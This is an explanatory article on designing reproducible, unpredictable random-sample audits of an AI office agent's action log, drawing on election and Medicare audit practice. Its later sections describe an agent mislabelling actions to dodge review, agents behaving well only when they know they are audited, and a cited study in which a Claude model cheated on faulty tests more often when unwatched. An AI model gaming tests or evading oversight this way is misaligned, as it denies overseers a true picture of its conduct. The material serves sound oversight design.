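| Reviewers looked at this kind of action | 1 |
| The overall estimate comes with a calculated standard error | 2 |
| If 10% of these actions were violations, the sample had a 95% chance of containing one | 29 |
| If 5% were violations, the sample had a 95% chance of containing one | 59 |
| The violation rate, if it is around 10%, is known to within about 5 percentage points | 139 |

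The lecture slides *Stratified Sampling* (2025) require at least two items from every stratum. The usual estimate of variation within a stratum divides by nⱼ − 1, which is zero if the auditor has read only one item. The figures of 29 and 59 come from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n reviews find no violations when violations occur at rate p. The last figure assumes the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

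The minimum can differ between strata. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes an audit sample of 400 facts about plants and animals that a language model had extracted from scientific texts. The sample contains 30 facts for each of four high-risk traits and spreads the other 280 over 35 traits in proportion to their size, with at least one for each. One fact shows that a trait was sampled but gives almost no information about how often the model gets that trait wrong. When the researchers published the sample, one of them had rated the first 50 facts, and the other 350 were unrated.

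A small stratum needs fewer reviews for the same precision because each review covers a larger share of it. For the 100 permission changes, 59 reviews would give the same 5-point margin as 139 reviews in a large stratum. Checking a rule that the agent must never break still requires reading the whole stratum, which raises the minimum for permission changes to 100. If the other minimums stay at 50, this lowers the number of reads from 225 to about 190.

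### When strata multiply

Even a modest minimum per stratum can require more reviews than the auditor has time for when the log is divided in several ways at once. Suppose the firm runs ten agents and wants at least 30 reviews for every combination of agent, kind of action and risk level. With five kinds of action and four risk levels, there are 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 strata, so the minimums alone require 6,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 500 hours. An auditor with time for only 500 reviews could do two or three per stratum.

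One solution is to merge strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* starts with five bands of stated confidence and merges neighbouring bands until each holds at least 25 outputs. For the office agents, the firm might divide only payments and permission changes by risk level. But merging removes the guaranteed number of reviews for each part of the merged stratum.

Another solution is to set a minimum for each category instead of for every combination. Each reviewed action counts towards one agent, one kind of action and one risk level, so 300 reviews could in principle provide 30 for every agent, every kind of action and every risk level. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026) uses this approach to choose 100 patent cases from 4,270. The researchers classified the cases in six ways and found too many empty combinations, so they required at least five cases in each category.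 Their program scores each case by how rare its combination is, accepts cases that bring the sample closer to its targets, and uses chance only to break ties.

That procedure ensures variety, but because a scoring rule determines most of the selections, the cases have no simple known chance of being chosen. The result is closer to a quota sample than to a stratified random sample. It can suit researchers who want to compare methods on varied cases, but an auditor who wants to estimate the violation rate of a whole log is better off with fewer strata and a random draw within each.

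### The EvoCowork audit

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCOWORK*, drew a small minimum from each of many strata. EvoCowork is a set of 240 office tasks for AI agents, covering presentations, documents, spreadsheets and work that combines several file types. Automatic judges score the files the agents produce. To check whether these scores agreed with human judgment, the researchers drew 240 outputs for people to rate.

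The frame was frozen before the draw and held 1,440 outputs from six combinations of model and harness. The researchers took 60 outputs from each of the four types of work, 15 at each of four difficulty levels. To choose each set of 15, they divided the outputs of that type and level into four bands by automatic score: exactly zero, above 0 to 33, above 33 to 67, and above 67 to 100. They took at least two outputs from every band that had any and spread the rest in proportion to band size.

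There are up to 64 strata, and drawing a minimum of two outputs from each uses at most 128 of the 240 reviews. Two outputs are too few to describe a score band on its own, but they ensure that people check the judges across the whole range of scores. Outputs with a score of zero, including missing files, stay in the sampling frame because a judge's mistake matters most there.

Two people rated each output independently, without seeing the automatic score or knowing which harness had produced the file. When they disagreed about a requirement, a third person decided. The raters agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.969 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a 100-point scale, the automatic scores differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 points for spreadsheets, 7.4 for combined work, 8.5 for documents and 9.6 for presentations.

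A simpler check had suggested the opposite ranking. Given empty folders, the presentation judges correctly awarded zero on all 60 tasks, while the spreadsheet judges did so on only 27. Yet the spreadsheet judges came closest to the human ratings of real outputs, and the presentation judges were furthest from them. A firm that tested its automatic checks only on obvious failures could therefore trust the wrong ones.

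The average differences are less certain as estimates for all 1,440 outputs. Because the researchers sampled equal numbers from each difficulty level, an easy output had about a 1 in 5 chance of selection and a medium one about 1 in 7, and the score bands changed these chances further. The researchers also allowed at most two outputs per task and balanced the harnesses, which makes the exact chances hard to calculate. Their account mentions no weights, so the averages describe only the outputs that people rated. It also mentions no seed, so an outsider could not repeat the draw from it.

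### Hard cases

If a stratum is smaller than the minimum, the auditor reads all of it and gives the spare reviews to the other strata. For example, if the agent made only 20 permission changes, the auditor reads all 20 and spreads the remaining 30 reviews over the other strata. Software may not reassign the spare reviews automatically. The Cursus script selects all 20 changes but does not reassign the other 30 reviews, so the auditor would read less than the firm had paid for.

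An empty stratum needs no reviews, but it should still appear in the results with a count of zero. Cursus builds its list of strata from the labels in the data, so a kind of action that never occurred would be missing from its output. If the agent usually makes about 100 permission changes a week and the log shows none, the auditor should find out whether the agent stopped making them or the log stopped recording them.

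Labels that the agent assigns to its own actions are more dangerous. Suppose the agent labels 20 of its 100 permission changes as reads. With correct labels, about ten of the 20 would reach a reviewer. Labeled as reads, each has a 1 in 311 chance of selection, and about 94 draws out of 100 would include none of them. The estimate of the overall rate would remain unbiased, because the auditor still knows every action's chance of selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same argument for strata based on a model's stated confidence, which can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate. But the firm set the minimum so that people would review permission changes, and the wrong labels defeat that purpose.

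The auditor should therefore assign strata from something the agent can't write, such as the harness's record of which tool ran or, better, the file store's access records. The Cursus script warns about rows without a label but then excludes them from the draw, so an agent could avoid review by leaving the field blank. Putting unlabelled actions in their own stratum, with its own minimum, prevents this.

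A reviewer who finds a permission change among the sampled reads should report the wrong label but leave the action in the stratum it was drawn from. The action had a 1 in 311 chance of selection, and moving it to the permission-change stratum would treat that chance as 1 in 2. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's conversations with AI systems, likewise recorded each message's group at the draw and never recalculated it, so that readers could check the sample as well as the labels.

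New kinds of action can appear midweek. If the firm lets the agent sign contracts from Wednesday, those signatures fit none of the five strata. Adding them to the largest stratum would give a new and possibly risky action the lowest chance of review. An auditor can prepare for this by defining a sixth stratum for anything that fits nowhere else. With the same minimum of 50, it would reduce the number of reads in the sample to about 190. If nobody planned for it, the auditor can still add a stratum after freezing the frame, as long as it's before the draw.

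Redrawing the strata after seeing the results can make chance look like a pattern. Suppose a sample of 55 payments happens to include 11 from each working day, and the auditor notices that two of the three violations were on Fridays. The violation rate for Fridays then appears to be 18%. But even if the day made no difference, at least two of the three violations would fall on the same weekday about half the time. An auditor who can choose among weekdays, suppliers and amounts will nearly always find some group that looks bad.

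*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026), a method for testing whether substitute datasets are fit for use, requires researchers to register any claim about a subgroup before they open the test data. Mahato and Dhungana add that even then, claims about small groups often remain unresolved. For the office agent, the Friday pattern would be a good reason to make Friday payments a separate stratum in the next week's audit.

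Elsewhere in their study, Liu and colleagues tested a revised harness that crashed in 31 of 120 runs. In the other 89 runs it scored 6.41 points higher than the original on the same tasks, but over all 120 runs the gain was 0.46 points. Because they had defined these two groups after seeing the crashes, they presented the larger figure as a diagnosis of the crashes' effect on the score and kept every run in the main result.

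## The recorded seed and the repeatable draw

The allocation sets how many actions reviewers read from each stratum, and a computer then picks those actions at random using the recorded seed. An outsider who repeats the draw from that seed would catch an auditor who later swapped an awkward payment for a harmless one. Repeating the draw would not catch an auditor who made 200 draws with different seeds and kept the most convenient one.

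### From seed to sample

A pseudorandom generator calculates each number from what came before. A very small one multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it gives 6, 1 and 8, so an auditor choosing three of 16 payments, numbered 0 to 15, would review those three. Starting from 8, it gives 11, 10 and 5. This generator is useless in practice because it repeats itself after 16 numbers and anyone who sees one number can work out the next. Python's standard generator, the Mersenne Twister, keeps 624 numbers in memory instead of one and repeats itself only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps.

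A script for the office agent could follow this outline:

```
stop unless SHA256(frame_file) = published_hash
rows = read(frame_file), sorted by action_number

for each stratum j:
    subseed   = SHA256(seed + "|" + name[j])
    generator = new_generator(subseed)
    sample[j] = pick n[j] different rows from stratum j

write draw_record
```

The script sorts the rows because a database may return them in a different order each time. The sort key must be unique and never change, so the supplier's name or a timestamp rounded to the nearest second won't work.

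Each stratum gets its own sub-seed so that the five draws don't affect one another. If the strata shared one stream of random numbers, one extra read in the frame could change which payments the script picked. Reusing the main seed for every stratum would also be a mistake, because two strata of the same size would then contribute the same row numbers.

### What the draw record contains

| Field | Entry for the office agent | What goes wrong without it |
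|---|---|---|
| Frame hash | SHA-256 hash of the list of 100,000 actions | If a repeat fails, nobody can tell whether the frame or the draw changed |
| Row order | Ascending action number | Row 792 is a different payment in the repeat |
| Strata | Five kinds of action, taken from the harness's record of which tool ran | Some actions land in other strata and shift the rows there |
| Allocation | 225, 100, 70, 55 and 50 | The repeat has the wrong length, and nobody can calculate the weights |
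| Seed | The number, where it came from and when | Nobody can restart the generator |
| Code | The script and its hash | Others have to guess how the script derives sub-seeds |
| Versions | The language and every library | A newer version may pick other rows from the same seed |
| Selected actions | All 500 action numbers | There is nothing to compare the repeat with |
| Changes after the draw | Every exclusion or replacement, with a reason | The reviewed list differs from the drawn list, and nobody knows why |

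Much of this list is routine in health-care auditing. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Statistical Sampling* (2018) is a guide for state units that investigate fraud against Medicaid, a public insurance programme. It tells investigators to save the seed, the random numbers and a numbered copy of the frame. It also warns against Excel's RAND function, which has no seed, so nobody can recreate a sample drawn with it.

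Changes after the draw are probably the easiest to leave out, because they seem routine. In one of the guide's examples, a team draws 40 claims and finds that the provider had already cancelled five and repaid the money. The team then calculates its estimate from the other 35. But five cancelled claims in the sample imply many more in the frame, so the remaining 35 no longer match the frame. The guide's remedy is to keep all 40 and have a statistician account for the cancelled ones. For the office agent, the equivalent would be dropping a sampled payment because it turned out to be an engineer's test.

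### Library versions and ranking by hash

The same seed can select different actions after a software update, because the update may change how the library converts the generator's random fractions or bits into row numbers. Suppose an auditor uses Python to draw one of 1,900 payments. Up to version 3.1, Python multiplied a random fraction by the number of rows and rounded down, so 0.4173 gave 792.87 and selected row 792. Since version 3.2, it has taken 11 random bits, which make a number from 0 to 2,047, and drawn again if the number is 1,900 or more. The new method is slightly fairer, but it selects different rows from the same seed. The statistics language R made a similar change in version 3.6.0, in 2019.

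Python's developers promise only that the basic random function, which returns a fraction between 0 and 1, will keep producing the same sequence from the same seed when used with a compatible seeding method. They may change the functions that shuffle a list or sample from it. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has frozen its older generator class, RandomState, so that old seeds keep working. Its developers recommend the newer class, Generator, for new work but do not guarantee the same output across versions. An auditor who uses either library's sampling function should therefore record the exact version of Python or NumPy, and anyone repeating the draw years later may have to install that version.

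A cryptographic hash avoids most of this. The script computes a number for every action i in stratum j,

rᵢ = H(seed ‖ j ‖ idᵢ)

where H is SHA-256, ‖ joins the parts as in a hash chain, and idᵢ is the action's identifier. It then sorts the stratum by rᵢ and takes the nⱼ smallest. SHA-256 is a fixed public standard, so a correct implementation in any language gives the same order, and the order of the rows in the file no longer matters.

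Ranking by hash also keeps the sample more stable when the frame is corrected. If the auditor finds the 12 payments missing from the log and adds them, the other 1,900 keep their order, and there is about a 70% chance that none of the new payments ranks in the first 55. With a generator that picks row numbers, inserting 12 payments near the top of the list would move every later payment down 12 rows, so the same seed would select mostly different payments. The auditor can also enlarge the sample easily by continuing down the ranking to payments 56, 57 and so on.

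The record must give the exact text to be hashed. An identifier written as "0792" in one file and "792" in another produces two unrelated numbers. Identifiers also have to be final before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, someone could try different identifiers for a bad payment until one ranked near the bottom.

### Repeating the draw, the judgment and the agent's work

A recorded seed lets an outsider repeat the draw, but people also use "reproducible" for two things the seed doesn't provide. One is repeating the judgment, which means giving other reviewers the same 500 actions and the same rules and counting how often they agree. The other is rerunning the agent on the same tasks to see whether it takes the same actions.

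*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to their names. The researchers gave four models profiles that were identical except for the name and collected 7,909 decisions. All the randomness in their own program comes from one seed, 20260612. They also released the recorded decisions, so anyone can regenerate every number and figure exactly without calling a model.

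The decisions themselves can't be regenerated in the same way. Three of the four models run on a company's servers, and the software the researchers used to reach them accepted no seed and set its own temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. To account for this, the researchers submitted the same profiles two or three times and measured how much the answers varied. They ran the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, on their own machine with the temperature at zero. They consider it the only one that others can reproduce "bit for bit", though differences in hardware can alter even its outputs.

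Each of these decisions took a single call to a model, and no tools ran. Rerunning a week of office work would be much harder, because the invoices are paid, the suppliers have replied, and the provider may have updated the model. A rerun also wouldn't show what the agent did the first time, since the agent might correctly handle an invoice that it overpaid on Monday.

Morla and colleagues also had one practitioner in each field rate the difficulty of every profile. The ratings matched 40 of the researchers' 48 labels, and recording the seed does not resolve the eight disagreements.

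An exact repeat from recorded decisions also does not show that the records are genuine. On the benchmark's public ranking, an entry has a higher status if the maintainers have run the model themselves on hidden profiles than if others have only recalculated its scores from the submitted records. Every result in the study, including the researchers' own, has the lowest status, "self-reported".

### A small published example

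Khan and K S published their seeds for four small audits of an automatic classifier. The classifier read 893 episodes in which a programming agent had edited code. It labelled an episode "unverified" if the agent ran no check after its last edit. For each audit, the first author drew 30 episodes with a given label and looked at what the agent had done.

| Classifier version | Label | Episodes with that label | Seed | Labels judged correct |
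|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unverified | 376 | 7 | 20 of 30 |
| 3 | Unverified | 245 | 41 | 22 of 30 |
| 4 | Unverified | 224 | 59 | 25 of 30 |
| 4 | Verified | 669 | 59 | 29 of 30 |

The last two audits let the researchers correct the classifier's count. Version 4 labeled 25.1% of the episodes unverified. Allowing for wrong labels in both directions, the researchers estimate the true share as 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033, or 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide mainly because each correction is based on 30 episodes.

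The seeds and the sampling script are public, but the episodes are not, because they are the authors' private work and contain passwords. An outsider can't repeat the draw, though the authors could repeat it in front of someone they trusted. Judging the same episodes again might give different counts. The first author admits that he at first dismissed one kind of quick check because it didn't look like a test, and later decided it was one of the agent's main ways of checking its work. He also helped design the classifier he was judging. The audits were blind, according to the paper, but the command that draws a sample takes the label as an input, so it's unclear how much information was hidden from the person reading the sample.

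The audit record lists the seeds but not how they were chosen. Nothing suggests that other seeds were tried, but the choice could have affected the result. If only 157 of the 224 "unverified" labels (70%) were correct, a single random sample of 30 would contain at least 25 correct labels about 6% of the time. The best of ten such samples would do so about half the time.

### Choosing among seeds

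Suppose 1% of the office agent's actions are violations and the firm draws an equal-chance sample of 300. The chance that the sample contains no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the firm can try 20 seeds and report one, the chance of getting at least one clean sample is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. With a sample of 500, the firm would need about 150 seeds on average to find a clean one, which a script could try in under a minute. The published draw record would still be complete and accurate, and anyone who repeated the draw would get the same sample.

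The firm can do this only if it has some idea which actions are violations, but its own monitor may have flagged them. The seed it picks can also look ordinary. The date 5 October 2026 can be written as 20261005, 05102026, 10052026 or 261005, and an invoice number or someone's birthday would look just as ordinary.

An honest auditor can end up doing the same thing. If 40 of the 55 sampled payments went to one supplier, the auditor may think the draw went wrong and run it again. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists this belief among common misconceptions. Any output of a valid generator is a random sample, and if auditors discard samples that don't look random enough, nobody can calculate an item's chance of selection.

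Choosing the seed from a short list can make some actions impossible to select, even if the auditor acts in good faith. If the auditor always takes a number from 1 to 100, there are only 100 possible samples of 500 actions. Together they contain about 39,000 different actions, so the other 61,000 can never be selected.

The remedy is to do things in a fixed order:

1. The firm freezes the frame, the strata, the allocation and the script, and publishes a hash of all four.
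2. A source that neither the firm nor the auditor controls produces the seed, at a time and by a method they named in step 1.
3. The auditor runs the script once and publishes the draw record before the review begins.

If the firm knew the seed before freezing the frame, it could alter the frame until the seed gave a convenient sample. It could leave out one of its 340 test actions, then two, then three, and get a largely different sample each time. The seed should also come after the agent has acted, since an agent that knew which actions reviewers would check could behave well only on those.

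Publishing a hash does not reveal the log. Morla and colleagues use the same idea for their hidden profiles. They publish a shortened hash of each profile and one hash of the whole list, so outsiders can confirm that the profiles existed before any model was scored on them and that nobody has swapped them since. A firm that publishes separate hashes for its payments should add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess the supplier, date and amount, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

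Dice rolled in front of both sides make a good seed. If the two sides can't meet, each can contribute a long random number, but whoever goes second could choose a number that gives the sample they want. To prevent this, each side first publishes a hash of its number, and both then reveal their numbers. The script hashes the two numbers together to make the seed. The side that reveals last can still work out the sample and refuse to continue, so the rules should count a refusal as a failed audit.

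### Election audits

Some US states require this order of events by law when they audit elections. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep drawing more until the evidence for that result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Colorado, the first state to run such audits statewide by comparing individual ballots, has used a limit of 9%, so an audit should have at least a 91% chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

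*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) recommends seeding a good random number generator from a physical source such as dice, so that observers can watch the seed being produced and check every selection afterwards. Colorado's election rules follow this advice closely. Each county hashes its file of machine-read votes and uploads it with a list of where its paper ballots are stored. The Secretary of State then holds a public meeting where members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have a seed of at least 20 digits. A generator based on SHA-256 turns the seed into a list of ballots to audit. Twenty digits allow 10²⁰ possible seeds, too many for anyone to prepare for them all.

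The number of ballots officials need to check depends on how close the contest was. With 64,000 ballots, a margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%, they need about 80 ballots on average if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it, and about 700 if they can only tally the sampled ballots by hand. In a town with 4,000 ballots, the comparison method takes about 300 ballots for a margin of 2%, but about 3,000 for a margin of 0.1%.

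The sample can safely grow here because the calculation allows for repeated looks at the results. Most sampling formulas assume a size fixed in advance. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives the example of a team that plans to review 100 claims, finds nine of the first ten improper and cuts the sample to 30. With a standard formula, the estimate from those 30 may be invalid.

The office agent's auditor can also expand the sample to a full count in small strata, provided the rule is set before the draw. For example, if the 50 sampled permission changes contain any violation, the reviewers read the other 50, which takes about four more hours. A full count of the larger strata would take too long, so the auditor has to accept an estimate.

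Election audits also depend on the stored ballots being the ones people cast. If someone has tampered with the boxes, a public seed and a repeatable draw will not recover the right result, just as they cannot restore payments that the harness never logged.

### Health-care payment audits

US health-care auditors review a sample of a provider's bills, use it to estimate the total overpayment and demand repayment, so the provider's lawyers have a strong reason to look for a flaw in the draw. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists what defence lawyers commonly request, including the seed, the generator's output, the numbered frame and the original data behind it.

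In the guide's main example, investigators suspect a physician of adding an unjustified charge to claims. They number 2,100 claims, draw 50 and record the seed in a sampling plan. A supervisor, an attorney and an experienced auditor sign the plan. The first random number is 18, so they review claim 18, and a second person checks that every selected claim matches its number. They estimate an overpayment of $68,955, and the case ends in a settlement. The guide also reprints a plan based on a real audit of 623,396 claims for patient transport. That plan names the program that produced the 100 random numbers but gives no seed, so a reader with only the plan and the list of claims could not repeat the draw.

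The guide describes itself as training material, but contractors who audit claims for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, have binding instructions. *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), issued by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires them to document the source of the random numbers, the program and its algorithm where available, the seed, and every step of the selection "exactly as done". They must also keep an electronic copy of the frame and get a statistician's written approval of the method.

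A contractor who breaks these rules does not automatically lose the case. Under the same instructions, a provider who appeals must show an actual error that affects the amount, and a missing document does not necessarily invalidate the sample. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) revised the definition of the frame and the calculation of the overpayment but did not change the section on random numbers. The contents page of CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2024) shows that the chapter was revised again in February 2024.

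That leniency makes less sense when a firm audits its own agent. In a Medicare audit, the provider has lawyers who will test the sample, and the contractor gains nothing from a seed that produces too few errors. A firm that wants a clean report does gain from such a seed, and often no opposing party checks the sample. A missing seed should therefore count more heavily against a firm's audit of its own agent than it does in a Medicare appeal.

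CMS is stricter about missing evidence. If a provider does not supply the records for a sampled claim, the contractor counts the claim as an overpayment. Suppose the office agent's sample of 70 messages contains two violations, and the firm has deleted the text of five others. The violation rate is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, if the auditor counts the five as harmless, and 7 in 70, or 10%, if the auditor counts them as violations. Reporting both figures would be fair, but counting missing messages as violations gives the firm a reason to keep its records.

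None of this guidance requires the seed to come from a source the auditor can't influence. RAT-STATS, the free program that many of these auditors use, generates a seed unless the user enters one. CBH is the organisation that manages Medicaid mental-health services in Philadelphia. Its *Forum Steps to Determine Sample RAT STATS Walkthrough Guide* (2018) tells the person drawing the sample to enter "the seed number provided by CBH", so the person with the list of claims doesn't choose the seed. This still relies on CBH to supply only one number.

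### Professional auditing standards

In audits of company accounts, neither ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, nor the PCAOB's AS 2315 requires a seed. Both allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias, but ISA 530 rules it out for statistical sampling.

Two documentation standards, ISA 230 and the PCAOB's AS 1215, require auditors to identify the items they tested. For a systematic sample, auditors need only record the source, the starting point and the interval, for instance every 40th invoice from number 452 onwards. The starting point and interval serve the same purpose as a seed, since anyone with the invoices can use them to repeat the selection. For a random sample, auditors can simply list the items.

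Both sampling standards normally treat items the auditor can't examine as failures of the control, much as Medicare does. ISA 530 also allows replacements in a narrow case. If an auditor testing payment approvals draws a cheque that the company had properly cancelled, the auditor picks another. The HHS guide advises more caution about replacements because they make a design harder to defend, and a logged exclusion is probably safer for the office agent too.

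An auditor of the office agent could meet the professional requirement to identify items by filing a list of 500 action numbers. Another auditor could then reread those actions, but could not tell whether the list came from the first draw or the 150th.

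## Keeping the selection unpredictable until the agent has acted

Even a complete record of the draw is of little use if the agent knew the selection while it was working. Suppose the firm rolls dice to choose the seed on Monday morning and saves it in a shared folder. The draw is fair and anyone can repeat it, but an agent that reads the folder can work out which action numbers the reviewers will probably check.

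### Random, unpredictable and repeatable

A selection is *unpredictable* if nobody can tell, before an action is final, whether reviewers will read it. Drawing at random gives every action a known chance of selection, and making the draw repeatable lets others redo it from the records, but neither makes the selection unpredictable.

| Selection rule | Random | Unpredictable | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
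| Roll dice on Monday and post the seed before the agent starts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run a spreadsheet's RAND function on Sunday night, with no seed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let a manager pick whatever catches her eye on Sunday night | No | Mostly | No |
| Take every 200th action, starting with number 200 | No | No | Yes |
| Freeze the frame on Sunday night, roll dice, then publish the seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

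The manager's choices are hard to foresee, at least for the first few weeks, but they have the same weakness as a quota sample.

### When to disclose the seed

Nobody should know the seed until the agent's actions are final, so that the selection stays unpredictable. After that, it can be published so that others can repeat the selection. It is safest to roll the dice for the seed only after the firm has frozen the sampling frame, because then the seed can't leak early.

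Some audits can't wait that long. If a privacy rule forbids the firm to store the text of outside messages, reviewers have to see the selected messages as the agent sends them, so the system needs a seed on Monday. The auditor can then generate a random seed, keep it where neither the agent nor the firm can read it, and publish its hash before the week begins. The seed has to be long enough that no one can find it by hashing every possible number. On Sunday night the auditor publishes the seed, and anyone can check it against the hash. This is still less secure than generating the seed after the agent has acted, because the auditor knows the seed during the week and someone could steal it.

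### Reusing a seed

Each week needs a new seed, because anyone can use a published seed to predict a later draw that reuses it. Suppose the office agent makes 1,950 payments the following week instead of 1,900. With the old seed, Python's current sampling function would pick the same row numbers for about 54 of the 55 sampled payments. Ranking by hash would pick different payments if the action numbers were new, but anyone with the old seed could calculate the ranks in advance. Adding one to last week's seed doesn't help, because the new seed is just as easy to predict.

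Reusing a seed also leaves most row positions unreviewed, even if the agent never learns the seed. Office work follows a weekly pattern, so row 30 may always be the same supplier's Monday payment. Over 52 weeks with 1,900 payments each, using a new seed every week would cover about 78% of row positions at least once, while a single seed would select the same 3% every week.

A firm that doesn't want to roll dice every week can have the auditor keep one long secret key for the year. The auditor publishes the key's hash in January and makes each weekly seed by hashing the key together with the date. Publishing one weekly seed does not reveal the others. In December the auditor publishes the key, and outsiders can then check all 52 seeds.

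### Asking a model to choose at random

An auditor could instead tell a language model to pick 1% of the actions at random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this approach with four models in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They wrote a company policy under which about 1% of customer requests should go to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. Each model saw one invented request at a time, with a short summary and usually an identifier, and decided whether to approve it or send it to review.

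In one test, every model handled the same 1,008 requests, each with a random 128-bit identifier. A true 1% draw would select about ten of them on average.

| Model | Requests selected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 | 0.89% | 0.41% to 1.69% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 4 | 0.40% | Upper limit 1.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2 | 0.20% | Upper limit 0.71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0 | 0% | Upper limit 0.37% |

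Sol's selection would pass an audit that checked only the rate, but its choices depended on the requests' identifiers. Six of the 1,008 identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of possible values, and Sol selected five of those six requests. Its other four selections were among 13 requests whose identifiers ended in digits with a low value, and it selected none of the remaining 989. In a second test with 1,008 new requests, Sol selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% and none of the other 990. The dependence on the final digits did not recur in a separate retest. Whoever assigned the identifiers could have influenced which requests Sol sent to review.

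The format of the identifiers could also greatly change the review rate. Many systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so identifiers from the same day start with nearly the same digits. When Ezaki and colleagues gave Sol 48 requests with such identifiers, written without hyphens, it sent 37 (77%) to review under the 1% policy. It sent none when the identifiers had hyphens.

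Without an identifier, the models selected no requests in 384 answers. They also selected none when the instructions told them not to use the identifier or any other field.

The models did much better when the researchers supplied the randomness. In a further test of 1,008 requests, each came with a random number, and six had numbers below the 1% threshold. All four models selected those six requests. Sol and Luna selected no others, while Claude selected one more and Gemini four more.

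Ezaki and colleagues conclude that trusted code should generate the random number, and that people who send requests should not be able to influence or predict it. They note that code could also make the selection, though they did not test this. For the office agent, the script already makes the selection, and giving a model the final decision would only add the risk of mistakes such as Gemini's four extra selections.

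Six rare draws are too few to show that a model would follow such draws reliably. The researchers did not test senders who adapt to the selection or models that try to subvert it. Each decision concerned an invented request, with no tools or earlier conversation. Of the 89 predictions the researchers made before collecting data, 21 did not hold. But the case for using code doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a firm can read and rerun a short script, whereas it would have to retest a model whenever the model, the instructions or the identifiers changed.

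Several copies of a model may also make the same "random" choice. In another task, groups of four agents did best if about a third took part, and each agent had to decide without consulting the others. When four copies of Sol saw the same identifier, 91% of the groups were unanimous, compared with 19% expected from independent choices. Explicitly telling the copies to choose randomly and independently lowered the rate only to 61%. A firm that asked four copies to pick separate audit samples might therefore get four similar samples.

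### Bias when the agent knows which actions reviewers will read

If the agent can tell which actions reviewers will read, even a perfectly random sample gives a biased estimate. Let *e* be the share of actions audited, *a* the violation rate when the agent's action is under audit, and *b* the rate when it isn't. The true rate combines the two:

true rate = ea + (1 − e)b

Reviewers see only audited actions, so their estimate centres on *a*. The difference is

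ea + (1 − e)b − a = (1 − e)(b − a)

Suppose the firm audits an equal-chance sample of 0.5% of the office agent's 100,000 logged actions, and the agent breaks rules in 0.2% of audited actions and 1% of the others. The log then contains 996 violations, but the audit would estimate 200 on average. Even if reviewers read half the log, the estimated violation rate would still be 0.4 percentage points too low.

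In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) measured how much a warning can change an agent's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 60 programming tasks, each with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 22 tasks without a warning and on 8 when its instructions warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. If a firm audited 10% of such sessions and showed the warning only in those, it would estimate a cheating rate of 13.3% on average, while the true rate across all sessions would be 34.3%. The tasks were unusually tempting to cheat on, and two other Claude models rarely cheated on similar ones, so these percentages don't apply to paying invoices.

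This bias arises only if the agent can tell audited actions from unaudited ones before it acts. A standing notice that the firm audits a random sample does not cause it, because the agent sees the notice before every action and any effect on its behaviour is the same whether or not the action is audited. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) derives the same formula and proves that the estimate is unbiased for every possible agent only if nothing the agent can observe before acting depends on whether that action is under audit.

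A firm that has been announcing which sessions it will audit can check whether the announcements biased its results. At the end of the week, it freezes the log, draws a second sample from the sessions it had not said it would audit, and compares the violation rates in the two samples.

### Whether audits deter an agent

An audit might also prevent violations, if the agent expects a penalty. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of law enforcement. An audit deters a violation if

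chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

A large enough penalty can therefore make up for rare audits. The office agent's payments have a 1 in 35 chance of review. If reviewers recognise 60% of violations, the chance of detection is about 1.7%, so the penalty would have to be about 58 times the gain. For reads and searches, it would have to be about 519 times the gain.

The argument needs four premises:

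1. The agent weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty.
2. It has a roughly correct idea of the chance of detection.
3. It cannot lower that chance by hiding evidence or learning the draw.
4. The penalty matters to the agent, and someone can make it large enough.

Evidence that agents weigh gains against penalties is mixed. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet's 22 cheats fell to 6 when the notice announced a human reviewer, and also to 6 when it said only that the session was recorded. They fell to 1 when the instructions told the model not to tailor its code to the tests. That sentence did not threaten detection, but it was the only one to name the forbidden behaviour. Sonnet may have treated the notices as hints about what the user wanted. In a related test, Ghosh offered the agent a command line falsely described as unrecorded. An agent avoiding detection might be expected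 to cheat there. None of the four remaining cheats used that command line, but four cases are too few to settle the matter.

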